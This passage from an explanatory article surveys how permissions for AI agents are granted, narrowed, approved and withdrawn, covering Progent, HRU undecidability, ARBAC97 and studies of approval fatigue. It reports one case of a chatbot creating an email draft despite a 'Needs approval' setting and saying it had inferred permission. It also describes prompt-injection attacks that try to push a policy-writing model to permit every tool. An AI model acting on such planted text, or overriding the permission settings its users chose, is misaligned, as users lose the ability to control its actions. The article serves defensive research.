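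In the developers' example, an agent works with email and the chat service Slack. The first update adds tools the agent didn't have, so it needs approval. The second limits Slack messages to one recipient, Alice, and takes effect automatically. When the agent later tries to send an email, Progent blocks the call and returns an explanation, and the agent completes the user's task in the next step.

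The model that writes the update in step 4 may be processing an attacker's text, such as an email that could cause it to propose a policy allowing every tool. But the email isn't part of the solver's input, so the solver would classify the proposal as a widening regardless of any justification the model generated.

This leads to a guarantee that the developers call monotonic confinement. Between two approvals, the policies *P*<sub>0</sub>, *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> and so on satisfy

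*Allow*(*P*<sub>0</sub>) ⊇ *Allow*(*P*<sub>1</sub>) ⊇ *Allow*(*P*<sub>2</sub>) ⊇ …

Progent applies an update automatically only if the new policy allows nothing beyond the current one. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the policy that someone last approved or the one the task started with, and let *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> be the policies after the first and second automatic updates. If *P*<sub>2</sub> allows nothing beyond *P*<sub>1</sub>, and *P*<sub>1</sub> nothing beyond *P*<sub>0</sub>, then *P*<sub>2</sub> allows nothing beyond *P*<sub>0</sub>. The same reasoning covers any number of updates, so every call the agent can make was already allowed under *P*<sub>0</sub>.

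The guarantee also makes mistakes harder to undo. If the model wrongly removes customer 4411 from the list, putting the customer back widens the permission and so needs approval, even though the assistant had that permission a minute earlier.

### Fixed policies for the whole firm

A firm usually wants some rules to hold for every task. In Progent, these are generic policies, which people write by hand and which stay fixed while the agent works. Progent checks the generic policy first and uses the task's policy only if the generic one neither allows nor forbids a tool call.

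No task policy can allow a call that the generic policy forbids. Progent's developers describe this as a second guarantee, that the two policies together allow only what the generic policy allows, but that isn't quite right by their own definitions. Suppose the firm's generic policy contains a single rule that forbids payments. On its own, it allows nothing, because Progent blocks calls by default, but combined with a task policy that allows drafts, it allows drafts.

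The order of the checks also means that Progent never consults the task's policy about a call that the generic policy explicitly allows. In their AgentDojo tests, the developers used the generic policy to allow non-sensitive, read-only tools. If Dana's firm did the same with the records tool, no later update could limit the assistant to customers who wrote in today. The firm should therefore use generic policies mainly to forbid calls.

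### What a narrowing can still let through

Monotonic confinement only limits how a policy changes, so it gives little protection if the starting policy is too wide. An ambiguous request such as "deal with the mailbox" might lead the model to allow far more than Dana intended, and every later policy could be narrower than the first and still be too wide. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Intent-Governed Access Control, which separately requires that the policy doesn't widen and that each action stays within the user's request. The system turns the request into a short-lived certificate and checks the effects of each call against it. If the policy lets the assistant draft replies to all of today's customers but Dana asked only about customer 4411, a draft to customer 4502 meets the first requirement but fails the second.

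Progent also doesn't address attacks that use only permitted calls, such as planted text that gets an agent to prefer one product over another, or attacks that change only what the agent writes. If Progent runs as a separate program between the agent and its tool servers, calls to the agent's built-in tools may bypass it because they don't go through those servers.

A tool can change while the policy stays the same. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that keeps its name and arguments but begins forwarding its data to an outside service. Comparing the policies from before and after the update would show no difference, even though the same calls now disclose data to someone new. A firm using the tool would have to treat the update as a change of permission and check whether the existing grant covers it.

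Rules that depend on history are harder to compare. Progent's rules check one call at a time, but a firm might also want rules that count past actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that if a policy can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is at zero, no algorithm can always determine whether the policy forbids anything.

Therefore, no algorithm can always recognise a narrowing between such policies. Replacing a policy with "allow everything" is a narrowing only if the old policy forbade nothing, so a general test for narrowings could also be used to determine whether any such policy forbids anything, which no algorithm can always do. The paper also identifies a more restricted kind of policy that software can analyse. Among other limits, such a policy can compare a counter only with a fixed number, as in "at most 50 replies a day".

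### Test results and the four approval settings

Progent was tested on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent and five ways of wording an attack. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the policies.

| Benchmark | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. A simpler defence that hid whole tools stopped fewer attacks and blocked more useful work, because it had to allow or remove each tool regardless of the arguments it was called with. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of the tools the task needed. Hand-written rules stopped every attack on that benchmark.

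The AgentDojo figures leave out two attacks that Progent isn't designed to stop, in which planted text steers the agent toward another legitimate hotel. The developers also corrected the scores of one Slack attack by hand, because the benchmark counted blocked calls as successful.

These tests used a setting that approves every widening automatically, to simulate a careless user. The developers compared it with three others on AgentDojo:

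| Setting | First policy | Later narrowings | Later widenings | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | accepted automatically | not used | not used | 2.5% |
| Refuse all widenings | accepted automatically | applied | refused | slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve all widenings | accepted automatically | applied | applied | 1.0% |
| Human review | reviewed by a person | applied | reviewed by a person | 0% |

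Most of the improvement came from the initial policy (first row), which the model wrote from the user's request alone, before the agent had read anything an attacker could plant. That policy cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. Updating it lowered attack success by another 1.5 percentage points even with every widening approved, presumably because many updates also narrow the policy.

The headline results therefore provide almost no evidence about monotonic confinement. When the system approves every widening, the comparison never stops anything. Refusing widenings lowered the attack success rate only slightly, but this benchmark's standard attacks don't try to change the policy. The developers also tested three attacks that did target the updates, for example with text asking the model to permit the tools the attacker needed. Even with automatic approval, these raised the success rate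 only marginally. The main support for the comparison is the proof, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

For the zero in the last row, the developers assumed a very good reviewer, one who would never give the agent unrestricted use of a tool that sends money and would reject any update that added a malicious address. How well a real reviewer would do depends on who they are and what they see.

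Only 6% of the updates widened permissions, so the other 94% needed no one's attention. This is probably the most useful finding for a firm like Dana's, because people who were asked about every update would soon click "yes" by habit. Progent can reduce the number of questions further with rules for particular tools, such as automatically approving those that read only trusted local data.

All the models in these tests are more than a year old. Besides GPT-4o, they include GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted most of the attacks, and Progent reduced their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Current models would probably start from a low rate too, so Progent would have less to improve. They may also write better policies. The proof would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how good the model is.

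### Trying another plan before asking

An agent might ask for a wider permission just because it chose a plan that needs more access than the task does, so Zhou and Zhang want agents to look first for an adequate plan within the current grant. The same inclusion test applies to the plan, which needs no approval if every action in it belongs to *Allow*(*P*).

A reviewer who sees only the assistant's plan may not notice that a request is unnecessary. The assistant might ask for the parcel company's delivery history to answer a complaint, even though the customer's record already contains the delivery date. The plan it chose needs that access, so the reviewer will find nothing to remove.

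An assistant requesting wider permission should therefore state which plans it tried within its existing permissions and why they failed. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend that approval screens show what extra access a request involves and whether a less intrusive option exists.

When an agent must explore before it can compare plans, Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising its access in stages. The user first grants limited access for exploration, the agent uses what it finds to look for a plan that fits, and any wider access requires a separate request.

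Existing systems handle only parts of this. MiniScope, for example, selects the permissions for a plan that the agent has already proposed, so it can remove unneeded permissions but can't find a less intrusive plan. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should also compare plans, because a test with a fixed plan measures only how closely the permissions match that plan.

An agent that searches for a permitted route within its grant may find one that the firm never meant to allow. If the "ready" folder still sent its drafts at five o'clock, the assistant could send a reply by saving it there, and might choose to because saving needs no new permission. The search is safe only if the firm's description of each action includes its effects.

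### A series of permitted changes

A series of policy changes might give someone a right they should never have, even if each change looks acceptable on its own. This concern goes back to Lampson's matrix, where some principals can edit other principals' cells. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether software could check for such a series in advance.

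In their model, the matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. A command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they all are, it carries out a list of operations. There are six kinds of operation: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create or destroy a subject, and create or destroy an object. The rows are subjects, which are the principals, and the columns are objects.

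Suppose the firm's system has these two commands:

- **Share management:** if *x* owns agent *a*, enter "manage *a*" into *y*'s row.
- **Give sending:** if *y* may manage agent *a* and may send mail, enter "send" into *a*'s row.

An administrator owns the assistant but can't send mail for the support team. Dana can send that mail but doesn't yet manage the assistant. Giving the assistant the right to send therefore takes two commands. The administrator first makes Dana a manager of the assistant, perhaps so that she can adjust its settings, and Dana then passes on her right to send.

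Harrison and colleagues say that a command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. A matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak. Many leaks are harmless, because people share access on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. If the firm trusts Dana never to pass on her right, it can remove her row. Nobody else in the example can send mail, so the assistant then can't get the right from anyone.

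### Why no general method exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Their proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. At each step, the machine reads one cell, and the symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

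The proof turns any Turing machine into an access matrix:

- Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another such right, in the row of the cell that the machine is looking at.
- A right called "end" marks the last cell so far.

Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command. Take the instruction "in state *q*, on reading *X*, write *Y*, move left and change to state *p*". On a tape that contains *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, with the machine at the second cell, the command has this effect:

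| Subject | Rights to itself before | Rights to itself after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *W* | *W*, *p* |
| 2 | *X*, *q* | *Y* |
| 3 | *Y* | *Y* |
| 4 | *Z*, end | *Z*, end |

When the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject. At most one command can run at any time, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

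The result rules out a single method that works for all systems, but it may still be possible to show that a particular system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues stress. Software can also search for leaks by trying sequences of commands. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes search methods that try promising sequences first. A thorough search will eventually find a leak if one exists, but it may go on forever if there is none.

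### Systems that can be checked

An algorithm can always give an answer if the commands are simple enough. Harrison and colleagues established the first three results below, and lecture notes from UC Davis, *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017), list the other two.

| Limits on the commands | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| None | no |
| Each command performs only one operation | yes |
| No command creates subjects or objects | yes |
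| Commands only add, and each tests at most one right | yes |
| Commands only add, and each tests at most two rights | no |

Even when an algorithm exists, it may be slow. If no subjects or objects can be added, the matrix has a finite number of possible states, but that number grows very quickly. Four rows, four columns and three kinds of right give 2<sup>48</sup> states, or about 281 trillion. Some narrower models are much easier to analyze. According to *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013), Lipton and Snyder soon found a restricted system in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

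The result for single operations had a flawed proof, which several textbooks repeated. Tripunitara and Li noticed in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that the proof ignored commands that delete rights. Deletions matter because, under the original definition, a subject that loses a right and then gets it back has caused a leak. They repaired the proof, and the result still holds. They also argued for a definition that counts only rights absent at the start.

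The two definitions suit different purposes. The firm wants to know whether the assistant could ever get a right it doesn't have today, which is the question Tripunitara and Li prefer. Progent compares each policy with the previous one, so it treats the return of a lost permission as new, much as the original definition does.

Most of the easy cases don't cover agents that start sub-agents. The command that starts a sub-agent usually performs several operations, because it creates a subject and also gives it some rights. Passing on a right often requires checking both that the giver has the right and that the giver controls the receiver.

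Even so, a simple argument can settle a particular case. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, the only command that grants the right to read requires the giver to have that right already, and nobody has it at the start. So nobody can ever get it, however many subjects the commands create. A similar argument works for Dana's assistant if the firm removes the "share management" command. Only Dana can send mail, she doesn't manage the assistant, and the one remaining command can't make her a manager, so the assistant can never get the right to send. *When Answering Is Administering* notes that Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, similarly lets users create a role only with permissions they already have.

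### Why one update is easier to check

Progent can use a solver because its problem is much smaller than the one Harrison and colleagues studied. The solver only checks whether one of two finished policies allows a call that the other blocks, regardless of what anyone might do next. Harrison and colleagues considered every matrix that any sequence of commands could produce, with no limit on the length of the sequence or the number of subjects.

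*SoK* (2025) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever try to exceed a fixed set of permissions. Progent avoids this problem by checking each call when the agent makes it.

Testing each update separately is enough to show that a whole series of updates adds no actions, as long as nobody approves a widening. This holds only for the policies that the system compares. If the assistant's own policy never grows but a new sub-agent gets a policy that allows sending, comparing only the assistant's policies would miss the leak. The comparison should therefore cover all the agents that work on a task and treat the principal as part of each action.

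Approvals reintroduce the older problem because each one can add a right that makes a later addition possible, as when the administrator made Dana a manager. Someone who sees only the current request might reasonably approve both steps without noticing that together they let the assistant write to customers.

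## Who may approve a change of permissions

An approval can allow a single action or widen what an agent may do from then on. When Dana confirms one corrected address, she approves only that request. Giving the assistant standing permission to send such changes would alter the rules for every later request. A firm can trust someone to approve single actions without trusting them to grant standing permissions. Dana knows whether a reply suits the customer, but she may not know what else the assistant can read and could therefore disclose in a message.

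Older systems separate the right to ask for an access decision from the right to change the policy. *When Answering Is Administering* gives the example of SELinux, a security system for Linux, which treats asking for a decision and loading a new policy as separate operations.

### Roles for managing roles

Role-based systems can also use roles to determine who may change permissions. The 1996 model by Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues includes administrative roles, whose members manage the ordinary ones. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) sets out rules for what each administrative role may change. Many systems at the time let a junior administrator, as the owner of a role, add or remove anyone and change the role's permissions. ARBAC97 separates these powers and limits each one.

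The main part of the model is a relation that controls who may give a role to whom:

*can_assign* ⊆ *AR* × *CR* × 2<sup>*R*</sup>

*AR* is the set of administrative roles, *CR* the set of possible conditions and 2<sup>*R*</sup> the set of all groups of ordinary roles. The entry *can_assign*(*a*, *c*, *S*) means a member of administrative role *a* may give any role in *S* to a user who meets condition *c*. The condition, called a prerequisite, depends on which roles the user already has. In the paper's example, a project's security officer may make a member of the engineering department an engineer on that project, but can't make anyone the project lead or bring in someone from outside the department.

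A second relation, *can_revoke* ⊆ *AR* × 2<sup>*R*</sup>, controls who may remove a role. It has no prerequisite, and its entries don't have to match those for assigning roles, so a firm can let more people remove a role than assign it.

A third relation controls who may add permissions to a role. Sandhu and colleagues explain that in a bank, application administrators decide that tellers may credit and debit accounts, while personnel managers decide who is a teller. Separating these powers helps protect the firm's rule that no agent may both draft and send, because the person who assigns agents to roles doesn't need the power to add the sending permission to the Agent drafter role.

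### The proposal to let the assistant send

For Dana's firm, the first relation might have two entries:

| Administrative role | Prerequisite | Role it may assign |
|---|---|---|
| Support manager | Registered agent | Agent drafter |
| Security officer | Registered agent and Tested agent | Agent sender |

"Registered agent" and "Tested agent" are roles without permissions that serve only as prerequisites. The IT department assigns the first and a test team the second. An assignment must also satisfy the firm's other constraints, including the separation of drafting and sending. Several people might try to make the assistant an Agent sender:

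| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Dana assigns the role | refused, because she has no administrative role |
| The support manager assigns it | refused, because the manager may assign only Agent drafter |
| The security officer assigns it | refused, because the assistant is already an Agent drafter |
| The chief security officer repeals the separation rule, then the security officer assigns the role | allowed, if the assistant is registered and tested |

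The proposal therefore goes to the person responsible for the separation rule, who has to repeal the rule openly. In the meantime, Dana can still decide on each draft.

ARBAC97 checks a prerequisite only when a role is assigned. If the firm replaces the assistant's language model and the test team withdraws the "Tested agent" role, the assistant keeps the "Agent sender" role until someone removes that too. Sandhu and colleagues chose this because people receive roles for organisational reasons that can outlast the original condition. The choice suits agents less well, since a new model or tool can suddenly change an agent's behaviour.

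The entries also don't show what several steps could achieve together. Someone who was both on the test team and a security officer could supply the missing prerequisite and then assign the role. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies (Extended Version)* (2010) defines the general question, known as user-role reachability, as whether any sequence of permitted administrative steps can bring a given user to a role with a given permission. This is a version of the question Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked about the access matrix, restricted to changes in who has which role.

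### What someone who only answers prompts may change

Agent software can combine deciding on a request with administering the rules. Many agents stop and ask before a sensitive action, and the firm might let a security plugin or an outside approval service answer some of these prompts for Dana. Some programs let an answer include a change to the rules, such as "always allow this". *When Answering Is Administering* was motivated by a weakness in a widely used coding agent that let a party trusted only to answer prompts also change the rules. The paper proves which changes a system can safely accept from such a party.

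Let *M*(*R*) be the set of actions that the rules *R* deny. The firm writes the starting rules *R*<sub>0</sub>, and the system is safe if nothing in *M*(*R*<sub>0</sub>) ever becomes possible, whatever the answering party does. Suppose the party proposes to change *R* to *R*′. If the system keeps no record of who wrote each rule, it may accept the change only if

*M*(*R*′) ⊇ *M*(*R*),

which means that every denied action stays denied.

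This is enough because if no single accepted change shrinks the set of denied actions, no series of them can.

Showing that the system can't accept anything more is harder. Suppose a rule forbids attachments and the approval service requests its deletion. Deleting the rule would do no harm if the service had added it, but the firm may have written it instead. Without a record of who added each rule, the system can't distinguish the two cases. If it accepted the deletion in the first case, it would also accept it in the second and the firm would lose its restriction, so it has to refuse in both.

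A record of authors removes this ambiguity, so each party can lift its own restrictions. Let *R*<sub>c</sub> be the rules written by party *c*. The system may accept a change from party *e* if, for every other party *c*,

*M*(*R*′<sub>c</sub>) ⊇ *M*(*R*<sub>c</sub>).

The simplest way to enforce this is to label each rule with its author and let each party delete or replace only its own rules. The approval service could then withdraw its own ban on attachments but not the firm's.

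The check has to consider each party's rules separately. If it considered only the overall effect of each step, a party could copy the firm's rule, remove the original while the copy kept the same effect, and later withdraw the copy because it was its own.

Both conditions permit some changes that Progent, which compares old and new policies, would treat as widenings. For example, a new "allow" rule might replace a prompt with an automatic yes. This is acceptable if the same party would have answered the prompt, because it could have said yes anyway. But a saved rule may also apply later, when Dana is answering the prompts herself, and would then take decisions away from her. The paper therefore gives a stricter condition for lasting changes, under which no request may move from "deny" to "ask" or from "ask" to "allow".

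Labels work only where a prohibition overrides any permission, so that each party's prohibitions stay in force whatever the others add. Some checks instead allow only the addresses on a list. Any addition to such a list lifts a restriction, and knowing who made the addition doesn't help. The system must refuse these additions or keep the list where no answer can change it.

The researchers tested the theory on thirteen permission designs in ten agent systems. For each design they needed to know what a party may change, how each check combines conflicting rules, and whether the system records authors. The theory classified five designs as safe, seven as unsafe, and one as safe in its permission check but unsafe in its sandbox, the isolated environment where commands run. All thirteen predictions were correct. The researchers ran nine of the designs and checked the other four against source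 code or a model of the policy. For five designs, they wrote down the prediction before running the system, which is the most convincing part of the test. The bounds are proved, so the results mainly show that these three facts describe real systems well enough.

Enforcing the bounds would disrupt little existing software. Of 2,227 plugins collected from one marketplace, 253 could answer permission prompts, but only two sent changes to the rules.

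### What "always allow" saves

A prompt shows one action, but if the user answers "always", the program has to turn that answer into a rule about future actions and decide how broad to make it. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to email a financial report. If the user chooses "Always Allow", the agent can then send any attachment to any recipient without asking again. Similarly, Dana might answer "always" to a request to send draft 802 to customer 4411 and unknowingly approve all outgoing mail.

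A saved answer can even override a prohibition. *When Answering Is Administering* proves that saving answers is safe for every possible set of prohibitions only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- The saved rule never takes priority over a prohibition.
- The saved rule covers only the exact request that the prompt showed.

Suppose the firm forbids the assistant to write to journalists, and the assistant's software follows the most recent rule that applies. When asked to approve a message to a customer, Dana answers "always", and the software saves a rule allowing all mail. That rule is newer than the prohibition, so the assistant can now write to journalists, although nobody decided to allow it. The designs of two of the ten systems in the study let a saved answer override a prohibition.

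ConLeash, a system by Li and colleagues, lets the user choose how broad the saved rule is. Dana might allow only this attachment for this customer, or any brochure from the sales folder. ConLeash describes each call by what it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. A later call goes through without a prompt only if it stays within the accepted limits on all four. Users can also set prohibitions that no later answer can override.

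On a benchmark of 984 recorded call sequences, ConLeash automatically allowed 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those exceeding the accepted limits. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). In a user study, 16 participants chose lasting but limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose "Always Allow" for a whole tool in the ordinary interface, and 15 preferred ConLeash. People seem willing to grant narrower permissions when a program offers them. However, the study is small, and a preference for the interface doesn't show that users chose the right limits.

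### How carefully people read prompts

All these arrangements depend on someone reading the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through a coding session displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic reviewer, which uses a model to judge each tool call, blocked 89% of the same commands.

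Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains the drop, though people who click quickly also get through more prompts. The testers had none of their own data at stake, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also published the results to support making its automatic reviewer the default. Even so, the drop is too large for the firm to assume that Dana would notice one bad request among hundreds.

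Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

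Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent made to their code less often approved four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secret files. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show whether adopting this habit would make someone more careful.

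Prompts can also leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects on files. A prompt for Dana should therefore show the recipient and the full text of the reply, not just "send draft 802".

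### Rules that users set in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected when they write rules beforehand. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering mail and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

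The first group approved or refused every action. The second saw only the actions that a model had not allowed. The third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
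| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, users had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions automatically.

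The group that set its own rules approved 66.8% of the prompts for unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. The reason is unclear. Setting rules may have made participants feel protected, but Yan didn't test that explanation. Some participants joined after random assignment had ended, and all of them went into the group that set its own rules. The difference between this group and the one with the model reviewer was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

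The result still suggests that an "ask" rule only postpones a decision. If the assistant never needs to read salary records, an administrator should forbid access outright so that Dana doesn't have to refuse the same request every week.

### Predicting what a user would say

Some researchers propose reducing permission prompts by predicting users' answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in imagined situations. They then built a model that predicted a person's answers from their earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% for the predictions with the highest confidence. For people with no earlier answers, accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four queries raised it by 10.8%.

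These figures measure agreement with what people chose, which may differ from what was safe. The participants were also judging imagined situations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that repeated approvals in daily work may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. If a tired person approves every request, a model trained on those decisions could predict them perfectly by approving everything too.

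A prediction also isn't an approval, because nobody has confirmed anything. The firm could reasonably use predictions to choose among actions the assistant's grant already allows. If it used them to widen the grant, it would be changing the rules based on Dana's past habits, and under ARBAC97 she has no right to change the rules even deliberately.

### What existing systems offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. It identifies three common aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. About half of the systems pursued each aim, but none fully achieved all three. AC4A, which attaches permissions to resources, and Prudentia, the planner that takes data labels into account, came closest, but AC4A's rules lack a full formal definition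 and Prudentia prompts the user too often.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. A user's first decision could therefore be hard to correct in most of the others.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents generally let users change their settings later, but tended to offer a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that the user can barely see or control. In one test, they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect the companies' code, and these products change quickly.

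Automatic review has since become more common. Anthropic made it the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's experiment suggests that an automatic reviewer catches far more dangerous commands than people do. But the reviewer approves or denies individual requests, so a firm using one still has to decide who may change the rules.

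### Two signatures to widen, one decision to restrict

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes treating the two directions of change differently. The proposal is part of AAM/5C, a reference model for large organisations whose systems can act autonomously. It involves three human roles: a policy engineer drafts the rules, an intent architect sets the business aims and the limits of autonomy, and a policy auditor checks the rules and how they are applied. Nobody may be both engineer and auditor for the same set of rules.

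| | Widening | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Example in Dana's office | let the assistant send replies | stop it from sending |
| Who decides | the intent architect and the policy auditor both sign | either of them alone |
| When it takes effect | after both signatures | immediately |
| When others learn of it | beforehand, through the proposal | afterwards, through a notice |

An emergency restriction can only use options that the signed policy already provides, such as lowering a limit or switching off a type of action. The policy engineer then writes the restriction into the policy, and both signatories sign the new version.

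Two people could not realistically approve every prompt, but they could approve changes to the rules, which are much rarer and, in Progent's tests, seldom widened permissions. People may also look harder at larger decisions. Anthropic reports that the same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, so this is only weak evidence that a second approver would catch a change that dangerously widens permissions. The two approvers should at least have different information. For example, one could check whether the support team needs the change, and the other could check what it would allow the assistant to disclose.

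The proposal also depends on classifying each change correctly, because otherwise one person could widen the assistant's permission through the faster procedure. Replacing a list of forbidden actions allows any previously forbidden action that the new list leaves out, even though the change can look like a restriction. *When Answering Is Administering* therefore recommends judging a change by how it affects what each check refuses. Progent's comparison of allowed actions could do this automatically.

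Goujon justifies immediate restrictions by saying that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. This is usually true of security in the narrow sense, but refusals can cause other harm. For example, if the assistant could also manage deliveries, a restriction might take effect after it had cancelled a late parcel but before it had ordered a replacement, leaving the customer with nothing. A system can reduce this danger by letting a started task finish, or by handing it to a person with a note of what remains.

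One person can stop the assistant in a minute, but restarting it widens its permissions and so needs two signatures, which makes a mistaken stop slow to reverse. If the auditor acts on a false alarm on Friday evening and the intent architect is away, the assistant may be unable to send anything until Monday. Someone who took over the auditor's account could also stop it on purpose. Goujon requires a deputy for every human role, which should shorten the wait, and would track the effect on availability with measures such as the share of tasks completed, with a target above 95%. Goujon's work is conceptual and reports no measurements, so these are only design targets.

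Withdrawing the sending permission would cause little disruption. The assistant can go back to saving drafts, and Dana can read and send them as she does today. Customers would still get replies, though more slowly. The firm would risk much more if it had meanwhile reassigned Dana and nobody else knew how to answer the mail.

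## Withdrawing permissions and re-checking old ones

Suppose the firm has let the assistant send replies, and the policy auditor then withdraws that permission. At that moment, one reply may be on its way through the mail server and another may already be in a customer's inbox. How far each message has got determines what the withdrawal can still prevent.

### The stages of an operation

Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing a permission has different effects at different stages:

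| Stage | Effect of withdrawal | What else the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant hasn't made the request | an enforcement point can refuse it | a check when the action takes effect |
| The assistant has read data and kept a copy | no further reads, but the copy remains | limits on using and sending the copy |
| The assistant has sent a request to another service | none on that request | the service's help in cancelling it |
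| The request has timed out without a reply | no second attempt | the service's record of the first attempt |
| Someone outside the firm has received the data | none | |

The firm can make up for some completed actions by taking another, such as returning an item it bought by mistake. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that provides such compensating steps for multi-step plans. But no compensating step can undo the disclosure of another customer's address once someone has read it.

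### A timed-out purchase

Suppose a parcel is lost and Dana lets the assistant buy one replacement. The firm keeps a shared count of items available, reserved and spent.

1. The assistant reserves the item under version 1 of Dana's grant.
2. It sends order 71 to the supplier, but the connection times out before a reply arrives.
3. The customer writes that the parcel has turned up, and Dana withdraws the grant.
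4. The assistant tries order 71 again. The enforcement point sees that Dana has withdrawn version 1 and refuses.

The retry is a new request, so the withdrawal can stop it. But the original order left the firm at step 2, and the supplier may already have shipped the item. Zhu and Wang's rule for unknown outcomes therefore keeps the count at 0 available, 1 reserved and 0 spent.

The firm has to ask the supplier whether the order succeeded. Until it gets an answer, Zhou and Zhang propose that it keep a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the grant that authorised it. This record matters if the parcel turns out to be damaged and Dana issues a new grant for one item, because the firm could end up buying two if the count starts again. Reusing the order number solves only part of the problem, because a supplier may recognise and ignore a repeated order without reporting whether the first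 one went through.

In ACR-Fence, Ding and colleagues describe how an agent that restarts from a saved state tends to write slightly different requests the second time. Other services treat these requests as new and may carry out the same action twice. The remedy is to record completed actions and give the restarted agent the recorded results instead of sending the requests again.

### Checking when the action takes effect

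An agent often reads an approval, then spends time preparing before it acts. If Dana withdraws her approval during that time, the assistant may still send the reply. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the service check the approval in the same indivisible step as the action. Checking only that the draft is unchanged isn't enough, because Dana can withdraw her approval without editing the draft.

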